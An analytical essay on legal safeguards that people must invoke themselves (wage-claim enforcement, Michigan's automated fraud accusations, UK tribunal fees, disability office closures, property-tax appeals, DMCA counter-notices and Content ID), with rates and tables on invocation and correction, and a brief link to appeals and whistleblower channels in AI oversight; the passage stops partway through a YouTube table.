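# Safeguards too costly to invoke: counter-notices, appeals and whistleblower channels, and what their record means for AI oversight

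## What a safeguard that must be invoked is, and what invoking it costs

Many legal protections are safeguards that must be invoked, meaning that they take effect only when the affected person, or someone acting for them, takes a step such as filing an appeal, a complaint, a claim or a defence in court. For example, a person whose video a website has wrongly removed, or whose insurer has wrongly refused to pay for treatment, often has a right to object, but must file something to use it. An automatic safeguard operates whether or not the affected person does anything. Appeals against automated decisions and channels through which employees of AI companies can report danger must be invoked, so their value depends partly on how much of a burden it is to use them.

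Anita Herrera won $20,000 from a San Diego office-cleaning firm, and nobody disputed her right to it, but she never received any of the money because the firm had switched names (Insurance Journal, 2013). To collect, she would probably have had to trace the business under its new name, show that it was the same firm and go after its assets, and a lawyer's fees could quickly have used up the $20,000.

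California's procedure for unpaid wages includes both an automatic safeguard and one that workers must invoke, according to the California State Auditor's *The California Labor Commissioner's Office* (2024). If the Labor Commissioner's Office, the state agency that decides wage claims, rules for a worker and the employer neither pays nor appeals, the agency automatically files the decision in court and obtains a judgment. The agency also has a unit that collects the money free of charge, but only for workers who refer their judgments to it. Between January 2018 and November 2023, workers referred only about 24 percent of judgments. Some of the rest hired private lawyers or went to advocacy groups. Others did not answer the agency's messages, or may never have heard from its staff.

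### From harm to remedy

People who have been harmed drop out at each of the six steps to a remedy: noticing the harm, recognizing that it was a wrong, learning that a remedy exists, filing, lasting through the procedure, and getting the result carried out.

The standard account of the early steps is Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980). They begin with an "unperceived injurious experience", a harm that the person has not yet recognised, and describe three changes that may follow. Naming is recognising that the experience was injurious. Blaming is attributing the injury to the fault of some person or organisation and believing that something might be done about it, which makes it a grievance. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if that party rejects it, even in part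 or merely by stalling. In their example, a shipyard worker who has installed insulation for ten years takes his trouble breathing for granted. He names when he comes to see his condition as a problem, blames when he holds his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible, and claims when he asks one of them to pay.

Real cases are less orderly. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or refer to the framework, describes people as moving back and forth along the path. But the three terms are still useful for identifying where a case stopped.

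Felstiner and colleagues argued that most potential disputes end early, before they reach any institution. Waiving court fees or setting up small claims courts therefore helps people who have already recognized an injury, blamed someone for it and asked for a remedy. Felstiner and colleagues suspected, without measurements, that if poverty or lack of schooling has stopped others at the earlier steps, easier access to court may widen the gap between the two groups. This concern bears on any plan to increase the use of an appeal by simplifying its form.

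People can fail to notice a harm done to them even when it is large and official. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to decide that people had obtained benefits by fraud. Roth (2018), in *Michigan Supreme Court weighs whether to allow UIA fraud case to go forward*, put the number of people falsely accused in the tens of thousands. A lawyer who had cross-examined one of the agency's caseworkers told the newspaper Northern Express that the agency sent its accusations to online accounts it had created for people drawing benefits. They had no reason to check those accounts once the benefits ended. He said a paper letter followed more than a year later, after the deadline for a challenge had passed.

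Lillian Scott said she never received the notices dated May 9, 2014. According to *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, the agency began taking her income tax refunds and part of her wages. In January 2016 she asked it to waive the debt for financial hardship. It refused, saying that debts arising from fraud do not qualify, so the finding she had not challenged in time also made her ineligible for a waiver. An appeals court held that she should have 30 days to file a late appeal, but the state's Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back. The appeals court took it up again in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023), nine years after the date on the notices.

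Many people who see a harm as somebody's fault act on it. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, Miller and Sarat (1980) used a January 1980 telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts. Interviewers asked about problems from the past three years that involved roughly $1,000 or more, and about 42 percent of households reported at least one. The table shows how many of every 1,000 grievances reached each stage.

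| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Accidents and injuries | Discrimination | After a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person made a claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Claim led to a dispute | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Person or opponent used a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Case reached a court | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Some of the drops in these columns reflect claims that succeeded early. Few injury claims became disputes because insurers accepted most of them straight away, and nearly all injury claimants received something. In discrimination cases, 58 percent of those who claimed received nothing. Multiplying the shares gives a rough estimate that about 83 of every 100 people with an injury grievance obtained at least part of what they asked for, compared with about 12 of every 100 who believed they had suffered discrimination. Nobody checked which grievances were justified, so these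 figures do not measure how many valid claims succeeded.

The discrimination figures suggest that a cheap procedure is not enough. Low-cost agencies for discrimination complaints already existed in the areas surveyed, yet seven in ten people made no claim. Miller and Sarat distinguished availability from accessibility and suggested several reasons why people didn't claim: the agencies worked badly, a rejected applicant needs another job more urgently than a ruling, and people who assert themselves, even successfully, get a reputation as troublemakers.

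Knowing that a remedy exists includes believing that people like oneself can use it. In the Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), a national survey of more than 5,000 US adults, 39 percent of people on low incomes thought they could use the civil courts to protect their rights, compared with 59 percent of people on higher incomes. Low-income respondents sought legal help for only 25 percent of the problems that affected them substantially, and higher-income respondents for only 32 percent. Money matters, but this seven-point difference leaves most of the failure to seek help unexplained.

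A person who files a claim may wait years for a decision. California law gives the Labor Commissioner's Office at most 135 days to decide a wage claim, but the California State Auditor found that the median in fiscal year 2022–23 was 854 days. More than 2,800 claims had been open for five years or longer. CalMatters (2022) reported that most workers drop or settle their claims before a hearing. A settlement may be a good result, but the average award was about $1,900, and a worker who needs that money this month has a strong reason to accept less now.

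Someone then has to enforce the decision. About 28 percent of California employers did not make the payments the agency ordered. Its free collection unit recovered the full amount in 12 percent of the judgments workers referred to it, some 600 out of 5,000. Those 600 were about 3 percent of all judgments in the period. An earlier study by the National Employment Law Project and the UCLA Labor Center found that workers collected on 17 percent of court-ordered claims from 2008 to 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' 2013 article *Many low-wage workers who won judgments were never paid*. These rates describe the hard cases, since most businesses pay before a judgment, according to KQED's *California Wage-Theft Law Needs More Enforcement Muscle, Advocates Say*. San Diego County now advances workers up to $3,000 of an unpaid judgment, or $4,000 if there was retaliation, and pursues the employer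 itself. It had recovered about $220,000 by July 2026, according to the county's *Workplace Justice Fund*.

### Who is on the other side

The same procedure puts very different burdens on the two sides. The classic explanation comes from Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). A quarter of a century later, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer called it perhaps the most influential article in its field, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* Galanter divides parties into one-shotters, who go to court only occasionally, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. An accident victim is a one-shotter and the insurance company is a repeat player. He meant the two types as ends of a scale, and he called his essay speculative.

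A repeat player has been through disputes before. It drafts the contract and keeps records with a future dispute in mind, and it has specialists at hand, so another case adds little to its costs. It can accept losing some cases, settle those likely to set an unwelcome precedent and fight those likely to set a useful one. The one-shotter has a single case, which is either so large relative to their means that losing would be a disaster or so small that enforcing it costs more than it can bring in. Herrera's judgment looks like the second kind once the cost of finding the firm is included.

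Courts and agencies add to this by waiting for claimants to come to them, which favours whoever has information, money and the skill to get through the formalities. They are also overloaded, and the resulting delays favour the party that already holds the money. Michigan held Scott's tax refunds while she tried to get a hearing, so she went without the money for every month of delay. Galanter observed that a legal system grants more rights than it has the resources to enforce, which leaves officials to choose whose rights come first. Many people do what he calls "lumping it" and let the matter go, because they lack information or judge the gain too small to justify pursuing it.

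### The kinds of cost

The cost of invoking is everything a person spends or risks by using a safeguard. Fees are the part that is easiest to count. In the Legal Services Corporation survey, 46 percent of the people who had not sought legal help for some problem gave worry about cost as a reason, and legal aid organisations turned away 49 percent of the requests they received. But money is only one of the kinds of cost:

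- Money: a tenant pays a lawyer to contest an eviction.
- Time: a cleaner loses a day's pay to attend a settlement conference, and another for the hearing.
- Learning: a patient has to work out which clause of an insurance policy the refusal rests on before answering it.
- Delay: a worker waits more than two years for a decision about last month's wages.
- Stress: a person accused of fraud has to go over the accusation again with strangers, what Galanter calls a psychic cost.
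- Exposure to a lawsuit: a user who files a counter-notice, the formal statement under US copyright law that removed material should go back up, must accept that the other side may take them to court.
- Retaliation: an employee asks for unpaid overtime and loses the job.

For many people the last two costs outweigh all the others, and a simpler form or a waived fee does not reduce them. Some costs also increase others. Delay adds to stress, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer has more to learn.

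### Measuring use and correction

An adverse decision is a decision against a person, such as a removal, a ban, a denial or a dismissal. The invocation rate is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge. The overturn rate is the share of decided challenges that change the original decision. The correction rate, which matters most to the people affected, is the share of wrong decisions that are corrected.

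Suppose an agency makes 1,000 adverse decisions, of which 100 are wrong. People challenge 20, and the agency rightly reverses 10 of those. The invocation rate is 2 percent and the overturn rate is 50 percent. The correction rate is 10 percent, because the agency corrected 10 of the 100 wrong decisions. The agency can calculate the first two rates from its own files. To calculate the third, it would need to know how many of the 980 unchallenged decisions were wrong, and it cannot assume that they resemble the 20 that people challenged.

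Surveys do not solve this. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a commentary on research of the kind Miller and Sarat did, notes that harms people never perceived cannot be recorded. An outsider can sometimes find such harms directly. Felstiner and colleagues give the example of unfair home loans, which a researcher can identify by reading the loan documents without asking any borrower. A similar check on automated decisions would take a random sample, including decisions nobody challenged, and decide each case again.

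A low correction rate can have causes other than the cost of invoking a safeguard. One is that the law never granted the right. Until July 2022, it was unsettled in Michigan whether people could generally recover money from the state when its officers violated their rights under the state constitution. ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* recounts that the state's Supreme Court then held that in most circumstances they could, in a case brought by people whom the unemployment agency had accused. Before that ruling, an easier procedure would not have given them a secure claim. Another cause is a wrong refusal, as when a worker files on time, lasts until the hearing and loses because the officer misreads the pay records. That worker needs a better decision-maker or a further appeal. Cost is the obstacle only when a person has a valid right that a competent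 body would uphold, but never reaches that body's decision.

The Michigan litigation shows how a remedy for one failure can also fail. The lawsuit began in 2015 and ended in a $20 million settlement. People whom a computer had wrongly accused, in some cases through an account they no longer opened, had to hear of the settlement and send in a claim form. The forms were due by April 14, 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023).

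AI oversight relies on similar safeguards: appeals for people who receive an automated decision, redress schemes (procedures for claiming compensation or correction) for people whom an AI system has harmed, and whistleblower channels for insiders who see danger or wrongdoing. The question for each is how many of the people it is meant for can bear the burden of using it, and how many errors and dangers will go uncorrected because the rest cannot.

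## How the cost of invoking decides who is protected

People generally raise an objection only when they expect to gain more from it than it costs them. The condition is p × V > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of succeeding and c is the cost of invoking. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2023) uses a version of it to explain which American homeowners contest the valuations behind their tax bills. The decision depends on what the person believes these values to be. Someone who has never heard of the appeal behaves as if its cost were infinite, and someone who expects officials to be biased acts on a low p, even if those officials would have agreed with them.

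Between 2013 and 2017, a British worker with a simple claim for unpaid wages had to pay £390 to get it to a hearing. Suppose her employer owed her £500, she had a 70 percent chance of winning, and there was a 60 percent chance that the employer would pay if she won. Winners could normally recover the fee, so she had a 42 percent chance of receiving £890, which is worth £374 on average. That is less than the fee, so she could expect to lose money by suing even though she would probably win. If the employer owed her £5,000, the same odds would be worth about £2,260. A flat fee therefore deters small claims first, including strong ones.

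### From appeals to corrected errors

The correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that people challenge multiplied by the chance that a valid challenge succeeds. Suppose a health insurer refuses 100,000 claims in a year, 20,000 of them wrongly. If 5 percent of the wrongly refused patients appeal and 80 percent of those 1,000 appeals succeed, the insurer corrects 800 of its errors, or 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80). Of the other 19,200 patients, 200 appealed and lost, and 19,000 never appealed.

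More appeals would help these patients more than better judges would. Doubling the number of patients who appeal would raise the correction rate from 4 percent to 8, while granting every valid appeal would raise it only to 5.

When nobody else appeals, this insurer has an overturn rate of 80 percent. One in five of its refusals was wrong, and it corrected one in 25 of those errors, so the overturn rate doesn't measure how often the insurer is wrong or how well the appeals system works. If 3,000 patients whose refusals were correct also appeal and lose, the rate drops to 20 percent, although the insurer has made and corrected the same number of errors.

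### What published figures can establish

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those who are refused. Three very different insurers could publish the same totals of 100,000 refusals, 1,000 appeals and 800 reversals. In the table, all the appeals come from patients who were wrongly refused.

| | Wrong refusals | Error rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful insurer | 1,000 | 1% | 80% |
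| Insurer in the example | 20,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Reckless insurer | 80,000 | 80% | 1% |

Published totals set only wide limits on the error rate. If every reversal was right, at least q × r of the refusals were wrong, where q is the invocation rate (here 0.01) and r is the overturn rate (0.80). That gives a lower limit of 0.8 percent. If the failed appeals were also rightly decided, q × (1 − r) of the refusals were correct, so at most 1 − q × (1 − r), or 99.8 percent, were wrong. Even this upper limit fails if the appeal body sometimes rejects valid appeals, as it did 200 times in the example.

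The distance between the two limits is 1 − q, the share of decisions that nobody challenged. With an invocation rate of 60 percent and the same overturn rate, the error rate would lie between 48 and 88 percent. With an invocation rate of 1 percent, almost any error rate is possible. An auditor could estimate the error rate much more precisely from a small random sample. About 19 percent of the 99,000 unchallenged refusals in the example are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 96 errors. The auditor could then estimate that between roughly 16 and 23 percent of the unchallenged refusals are wrong.

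### When a wrong decision pays

A low correction rate can also lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a wrong refusal saves the decision-maker an amount g. If the person challenges it and wins, the decision-maker must pay g plus a penalty h, which can include a fine, legal costs and bad publicity. With a correction rate of k, the average profit on a wrong refusal is g − k × (g + h), so wrong refusals are profitable on average whenever k is below g/(g + h). To make them unprofitable, the penalty must exceed g × (1 − k)/k.

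| Correction rate | Penalty at which a wrong refusal stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the amount saved |
| 4% | 24 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 50% | the amount saved |
| 80% | a quarter of the amount saved |

If each wrong refusal in the example saves $1,000, the insurer saves $20 million, pays back $800,000 and keeps $19.2 million. A penalty would have to be $24,000 for each of the 800 lost appeals, on top of repayment, to cancel that profit. Without a penalty, the insurer at worst pays what it already owed, so refusing is profitable unless every wrong refusal is corrected.

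None of this requires bad intentions. An insurer deciding whether to pay a doctor to double-check refusals makes the same calculation, and at a correction rate of 4 percent the doctor will look like a waste of money. The calculation doesn't apply to officials who gain nothing by refusing, and a decision-maker may care about being right for its own sake. But an organisation that profits from refusals often designs the appeal procedure too, and each extra form it requires lowers k.

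### The argument for deliberate ordeals

A burden on applicants can do some good if it deters those with little to gain. The classic argument comes from the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. They consider a government that wants to help people in need but cannot see directly who they are. It can impose an "ordeal", a burden that benefits nobody in itself. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another would gain only 10. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each of them deters the second applicant, and the first still comes out 89 ahead. According to Zeckhauser's later paper, *Strategic Sorting*, the most common ordeal in health care is waiting.

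People who accept a restriction may themselves benefit from it. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example in which the government limits how much a recipient of aid may earn. The limit discourages high earners from working less to pose as low earners. With fewer impostors, the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575, which leaves the recipient better off despite earning less.

Something similar could be true of appeals, because reviewers have limited hours and every hopeless appeal delays the good ones. Many more weak claims would lengthen California's already long waits for wage decisions.

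The argument holds only if, as Nichols and Zeckhauser state, restrictions cost impostors substantially more than they cost the intended recipients. An appeals system needs to separate valid objections from invalid ones, which means sorting them by their chance of success, p. A flat cost instead sorts them by p × V, where V is the value of the claim. If an appeal costs £500, a person with an 80 percent chance of winning £500 will drop it, because the claim is worth only £400 on average. A person with a 5 percent chance of winning £20,000 will go ahead, because that claim is worth £1,000.

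The same burden is also harder on some people than on others. Waiting in line costs a highly paid person more in lost earnings, which is why economists expect it to put off people who don't need help. A confusing form is harder for someone with little schooling. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that Nichols and Zeckhauser's kind of model can give the opposite result if the burden is mental effort instead of time.

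*Symposium Ethics of Economic Ordeals* includes scholars who object on principle that it humiliates people to make them perform pointless tasks for benefits that are already theirs by right. The objection is especially strong for appeals, because a person with a valid appeal must go through the ordeal to undo somebody else's mistake.

### Britain's tribunal fees

Until July 2013, British workers could bring claims for free to employment tribunals, which decide most disputes about rights at work. The government then introduced fees of £390 for simpler claims and £1,200 for the rest, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. It wanted to shift some of the cost from taxpayers to users, discourage weak claims and encourage earlier settlements. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees in court, and the judges reviewed what had happened since the fees were introduced in the judgment reproduced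 in Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017).

Officials had assumed that claims would fall by 1 to 5 percent for every £100 of fee, which implies that claims with a £390 fee would fall by at most about 20 percent. Claims overall fell by 66 to 70 percent, and those with the lower fee fell by more than those with the higher fee. The Ministry of Justice estimated that an improving economy would have reduced claims by individuals by only about 8 percent.

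Weak claims did not disappear faster than strong ones. According to the UK Supreme Court, the proportion of claims that succeeded was consistently lower after the fees came in, and the government accepted that it had no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. The claims that disappeared were the small ones, as the condition for acting predicts. In successful race discrimination cases, the share of awards below £3,000 fell from 34 percent to 8 percent, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. In 2013 the median award for unpaid wages was £900, and a quarter of the workers who won received less than £500. An official study found that only 49 percent of winners received full payment, even after taking steps to enforce the award. The fees applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have removed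 two-thirds of claims so suddenly.

The fees did not bring more settlements either. Acas, the public conciliation service, settled 33 percent of claims in both 2011/12 and 2012/13, 8 percent in 2014/15, and 31 percent in 2015/16. Commentators reported that some employers waited to see whether the worker would pay the fee before negotiating.

People on low incomes could apply for a waiver, but this was another safeguard they had to invoke. Officials had expected about 77 percent of claimants to qualify for a full or partial waiver. The actual share started very low and had reached about 29 percent by 2016. A couple with £3,000 in savings had to pay in full whatever their income, so a redundancy payment could make a woman who lost her job through discrimination ineligible. The government could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, and did so 31 times in a year when people brought 86,130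 claims.

In July 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously struck the fees down. The Court of Appeal had earlier refused to infer from the fall in claims that people couldn't afford to sue. The Supreme Court instead asked how the fees were likely to affect behaviour in the real world. It held that a fee is unaffordable if a household on a low or middle income has to give up an acceptable standard of living to pay it. It added that even an affordable fee blocks access to justice if it makes bringing a claim "futile or irrational", which is close to saying that c exceeds p × V. The government stopped charging at once and promised refunds, which ESCR-Net put at about £30–35 million. In *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, the lawyer Michael Ford sees very significant consequences for any system that leaves individuals to enforce employment or social rights.

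The judges also reasoned that tribunal claims protect workers who never bring one, since employers respect employment rights partly because they know that workers can sue. The court therefore rejected the assumption in the government's impact assessment that claims benefit only the people involved. If employers obey the law because they know they can be sued, there will be few violations and few claims, and a low number of claims is a good sign.

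But the threat deters employers only if workers would probably sue when their employers broke the law. The incentive formula depends on the share of wrongs that are corrected, and the number of claims is a poor measure of that share. The employers who waited to see whether a worker would pay had evidently noticed that the threat had weakened.

### Closing disability offices

Deshpande and Li studied a burden that nobody had designed to screen out applicants. The US Social Security Administration runs local offices where staff help people apply for disability benefits, but other officials make the medical decisions. The agency had closed 118 of these offices since 2000. Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications in the two groups had followed similar trends until the closures, so applications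 in the second group indicate what would have happened in the first if its offices had stayed open.

If the extra trouble had mostly put off people who didn't qualify, the number of people receiving benefits would have fallen by less than the number applying. It fell by more: applications dropped by 10 percent and new recipients by 16 percent. An average application therefore became about 7 percent less likely to succeed (0.84 ÷ 0.90). The effect varied greatly with the strength of the case:

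| Type of applicant | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never accepted | 4.8% |
| Refused at first, accepted on appeal | 34% |
| Accepted at once, might recover | 17% |
| Accepted at once, not expected to recover | 3.3% |

Applications fell most among people with valid claims that the agency tends to reject at first. They fell by 14 percent among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5 percent among college graduates. Yet the drive to the nearest office had grown by only about ten minutes and the wait on arrival by about five. Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and only 4 percent to the longer drive.

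The result makes overturn rates harder to interpret. If people with valid objections are at least as likely to appeal as people without them, and the appeal body decides correctly, then the overturn rate is the highest the error rate could be. The office closures don't disprove the first assumption, but they show that when applying gets harder, people with valid claims can drop out at a higher rate than everyone else.

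Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. This estimate depends on the government's own standard of who deserves benefits. If only the most severely disabled deserve them, the closures did more good than harm.

Other experiments support the use of ordeals. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues found that making households apply in person for a welfare programme, instead of enrolling them automatically, mainly put off the richer ones. When Finkelstein and Notowidigdo offered people in the United States help with enrolling for food assistance, those who enrolled as a result were healthier on average and qualified for smaller payments. This suggests that the hassle had been keeping out people with less need. Nichols and Zeckhauser's mechanism is therefore real, but whether it works depends on the burden and on who bears it. Most appeals require paperwork,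 evidence and an argument about rules, which probably makes them more like a disability application than a trip to a registration office.

### Who contests a property-tax bill

Low use also doesn't necessarily mean that most decisions are right. Property taxes offer a way to check, because American officials tax homeowners on the estimated value of their homes, and sale prices later give an independent measure of how accurate the estimates were. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-Leon and Howard, 2021) found that minority homeowners had valuations 5 to 6 percent higher, relative to market price, than their neighbours in areas of about 1,200 people. They therefore had more reason to appeal, but in Cook County, which includes Chicago, they appealed less, won less often when they did, and typically got smaller reductions when they won.

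An appeal to Cook County's Board of Review is free and its staff offer help, so money is not the obvious barrier. Yet according to the Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025), homeowners appealed 11 percent of valuations from 2021 to 2023 in neighbourhoods with a median household income below $50,000, and 46 percent where it was $150,000 or more. Those in the richest areas also won slightly more often, 44 percent of the time against 38 percent. Homeowners in mostly white neighbourhoods appealed much more than those in mostly Black or Latino neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

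Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Officials had lowered many valuations in poorer parts of Chicago in 2021, so owners there had less reason to appeal. Owners in richer areas also had more to gain from the same paperwork. The treasurer's totals imply that a successful appeal took about $4,000 off the assessed value of a home in the poorest areas and about $8,900 in the richest.

When one owner wins a reduction, those who did not appeal generally pay more, even if their valuations were right to begin with, because local governments set out to raise a fixed sum. The treasurer's office calculated that appeals raised homeowners' bills by 9.8 percent in the poorest neighbourhoods and 5.2 percent in the richest. Businesses appealed three-quarters of their valuations in the years when officials reassessed them, and shifted nearly $2 billion in taxes onto homeowners over three years.

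Apartment owners have an advantage because their building associations often appeal for everyone at once. This helps explain the 91 percent appeal rate in central Chicago. An owner there can benefit from an appeal without filling in a form or knowing that appeals exist.

Holz and colleagues tested whether homeowners who don't appeal are content. They randomly divided homeowners in Indianapolis into four groups. The first received no help, the second learned how much an appeal saves on average, the third also got a step-by-step guide to filing, and the fourth got all of this plus a financial incentive to appeal. The guide raised the share of homeowners who appealed by 33 percentage points, from about 7 percent, so those who don't appeal are not always content. Before the experiment, only 40 percent of Black and Hispanic homeowners knew that they could appeal, compared with 64 percent of other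 homeowners.

The guide increased filing about equally among minority and other homeowners, but only the other homeowners won more reductions as a result. In a separate experiment, officials were less likely to answer minority homeowners' requests for help with an appeal, even when the homeowners mentioned evidence that the valuation was too high. A chatbot can now write a similar guide for anyone who asks, so more people will probably appeal. But for the minority homeowners in Indianapolis, the greater obstacle was that a valid appeal was less likely to succeed.

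## Copyright counter-notices and defences in court

Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 governs copyright owners' complaints about material users post online. Under its "safe harbor", a platform that removes the material quickly after a complaint does not have to pay damages for the user's infringement. A user who thinks the complaint was wrong can file a counter-notice. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) recount in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* that Senator John Ashcroft added this protection for users at the last minute.

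### From notice to lawsuit

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the owner starts by sending the platform a notice that identifies the work, gives the location of the infringing copy and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized its use. The owner needs no lawyer and does not have to register the copyright first. The platform must remove the material "expeditiously" and promptly tell the user. A user who wants it back has to send a counter-notice containing:

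- a signature, and a description of the material and where it was
- a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the user believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake
- the user's name, address and telephone number
- consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and agreement to accept legal papers from the person who complained.

The platform forwards the counter-notice to the copyright owner. It must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner tells the platform it has sued the user.

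| Step | Cost to the owner | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A short form, which software can fill in | None yet |
| Removal | None | Loses the audience and any income at once |
| Counter-notice | None | Has to judge a legal question, reveal an address and risk a lawsuit |
| Waiting period | Has to decide whether to sue | Stays offline for another two to three weeks |
| Lawsuit | Has to register the copyright, if the work is American, and go to federal court | Has to pay for a defence |

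The two sides also swear to different things under penalty of perjury. The owner swears only that the sender has authority to act, while the user has to swear to a belief about the removal itself, which often depends on a difficult point of copyright law.

Platforms must close the accounts of repeat infringers to keep their safe harbor, so a user who ignores several notices may lose everything in the account.

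Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice or counter-notice owes damages, but platforms told Urban and colleagues that suing over false notices was slow, expensive and unlikely to recover much. Courts have generally not held senders liable if they honestly believed their complaint, even if they hadn't fully investigated it. In 2004, however, a federal court ruled against Diebold, a voting machine maker, for using notices to suppress embarrassing material.

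Removal is the safer choice for the platform. Leaving infringing material up can cost it as much as $150,000 per work. Suppose a platform is 99 percent sure that a video is lawful. If the copyright owner is certain to sue and would receive the maximum for an infringement, leaving the video up costs the platform $1,500 on average, far more than most videos earn. Removing a lawful video costs it almost nothing, because a user must meet a high standard to win a lawsuit over the removal, and platforms routinely limit such claims in their terms of service.

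Most of the platforms in Urban and colleagues' interviews removed material even when they doubted the complaint, and four complied with every notice. One that reviewed borderline cases compared each refusal to "betting the company". Some smaller platforms pushed back, partly because they depend on their users' goodwill. One asked senders to withdraw notices against material that looked lawful, but removed the material if they refused.

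Sending notices has meanwhile become very easy. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google's search engine received 250,000 removal requests a year fifteen years ago and more than five billion in 2025. Many of the recent requests were for pages that Google had never listed.

### Why so few users file counter-notices

In the first of three studies, Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and senders of notices. Only one respondent reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many, including some large services that handled thousands of notices each year, had received none.

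The platforms say users rarely send counter-notices mainly because the wording of a typical notice frightens them and few know enough law to estimate their chances against a media company's lawyers. Some platforms hesitated to encourage a counter-notice even against a plainly invalid complaint, because the user might end up in court. One respondent described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed complaints about their former wives' pictures to obtain the women's addresses, which a counter-notice would disclose. The wait for material to be restored can also make a counter-notice useless. In October 2008, YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign videos, and a delay of 10 business days would have used up much of the time left before the election.

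Pirates outside the United States have less to fear from an American lawsuit. One rightsholder that had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices received seven counter-notices in two years. Two resulted from its own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew it would not sue them there. The threat of a lawsuit best deters people who live in the United States and have something to lose, so it often reverses Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition that an ordeal should deter impostors most.

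For the other two studies, the researchers drew random samples from 108 million removal requests made over six months of 2013 and held in Lumen, a public archive. They and a team of law students checked each sampled request by hand. One sample contained 1,826 requests of all kinds, and the other contained 1,732 requests to Google Image Search. The 2016 report found that 28.4 percent of the requests in the first sample raised questions about their validity. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) put the figure at 31 percent in *Takedown in two worlds*.

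About 4 percent of the requests in the first sample targeted material that clearly was not the work in question. One complaint in the archive, about a song by the singer Usher, pointed to the film *House of Usher*. Another 15 percent of requests did not properly identify the work or the material, and about 7 percent targeted material that might have been defended as fair use, the rule that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. In the image sample, 70 percent of requests were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of them. Without that sender, the figure was 37 percent.

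A questionable request does not always remove lawful material, since a badly completed notice can still point to a pirated film. More than two-thirds of the requests in the first sample concerned torrent or file-search sites. The estimate may also be too low. In 26 percent of cases the reviewers could not examine the material, which was already gone, and they assumed the sender was right unless something else suggested otherwise.

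The most detailed criticism, Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, objects that Google helped pay for the research, that most of the notices went to Google, and that the researchers interviewed no users who had lost material. Those users might have given less sympathetic reasons for not filing a counter-notice, such as knowing that they had infringed or finding it easier to post the same file again. The critic quotes a lawyer who received more than 700 emails in a week from people seeking help with copyright complaints, and who said that most of those the lawyer spoke to had infringed.

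Urban and colleagues said that their funders had no influence on the work, and warned against applying the results to all notices. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) calls their 2017 reply to their critics very persuasive. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move a figure of 28 percent by only about two points either way.

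The samples can reveal little about counter-notices because Google received 99.4 percent of the notices, most of them about its search results. The researchers found no use of the counter-notice procedure, but section 512 does not require search engines to tell a website's owner about a complaint or to offer a counter-notice. The evidence that users rarely object therefore comes from the interviews and from figures that YouTube began to publish in 2021.

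### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube handles nearly all copyright complaints through its own system, Content ID, before anyone sends a formal notice. Record companies, film studios and other approved rightsholders supply copies of their works. Software turns each copy into a digital fingerprint, compares it with uploaded videos and makes a claim when it finds a match. The rightsholder can block the video, track its audience or collect its advertising income. In more than 90 percent of claims, rightsholders take the income and leave the video up.

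An uploader can dispute the claim without the oath or the consent to a lawsuit that a counter-notice requires. The claimant then has 30 days to release or uphold the claim, which expires if the claimant does not answer. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant must then drop the claim or file a formal removal request. The uploader needs a counter-notice to get the video back only after a removal request, and only a counter-notice can force the claimant to go to court or let the video return.

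The table follows claims made in the first half of 2021. The first three numbers come from the company's own report, YouTube (2021). A commentary on it, *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, reports that uploaders answered 8.9 percent of the formal removals with a counter-notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those counter-notices led to a lawsuit.

| Stage | Number | Per million claims |
|---|---|---|
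| Content ID claims | 722,649,569 | 1,000,000 |
| Disputes | 3,698,019 | 5,117 |
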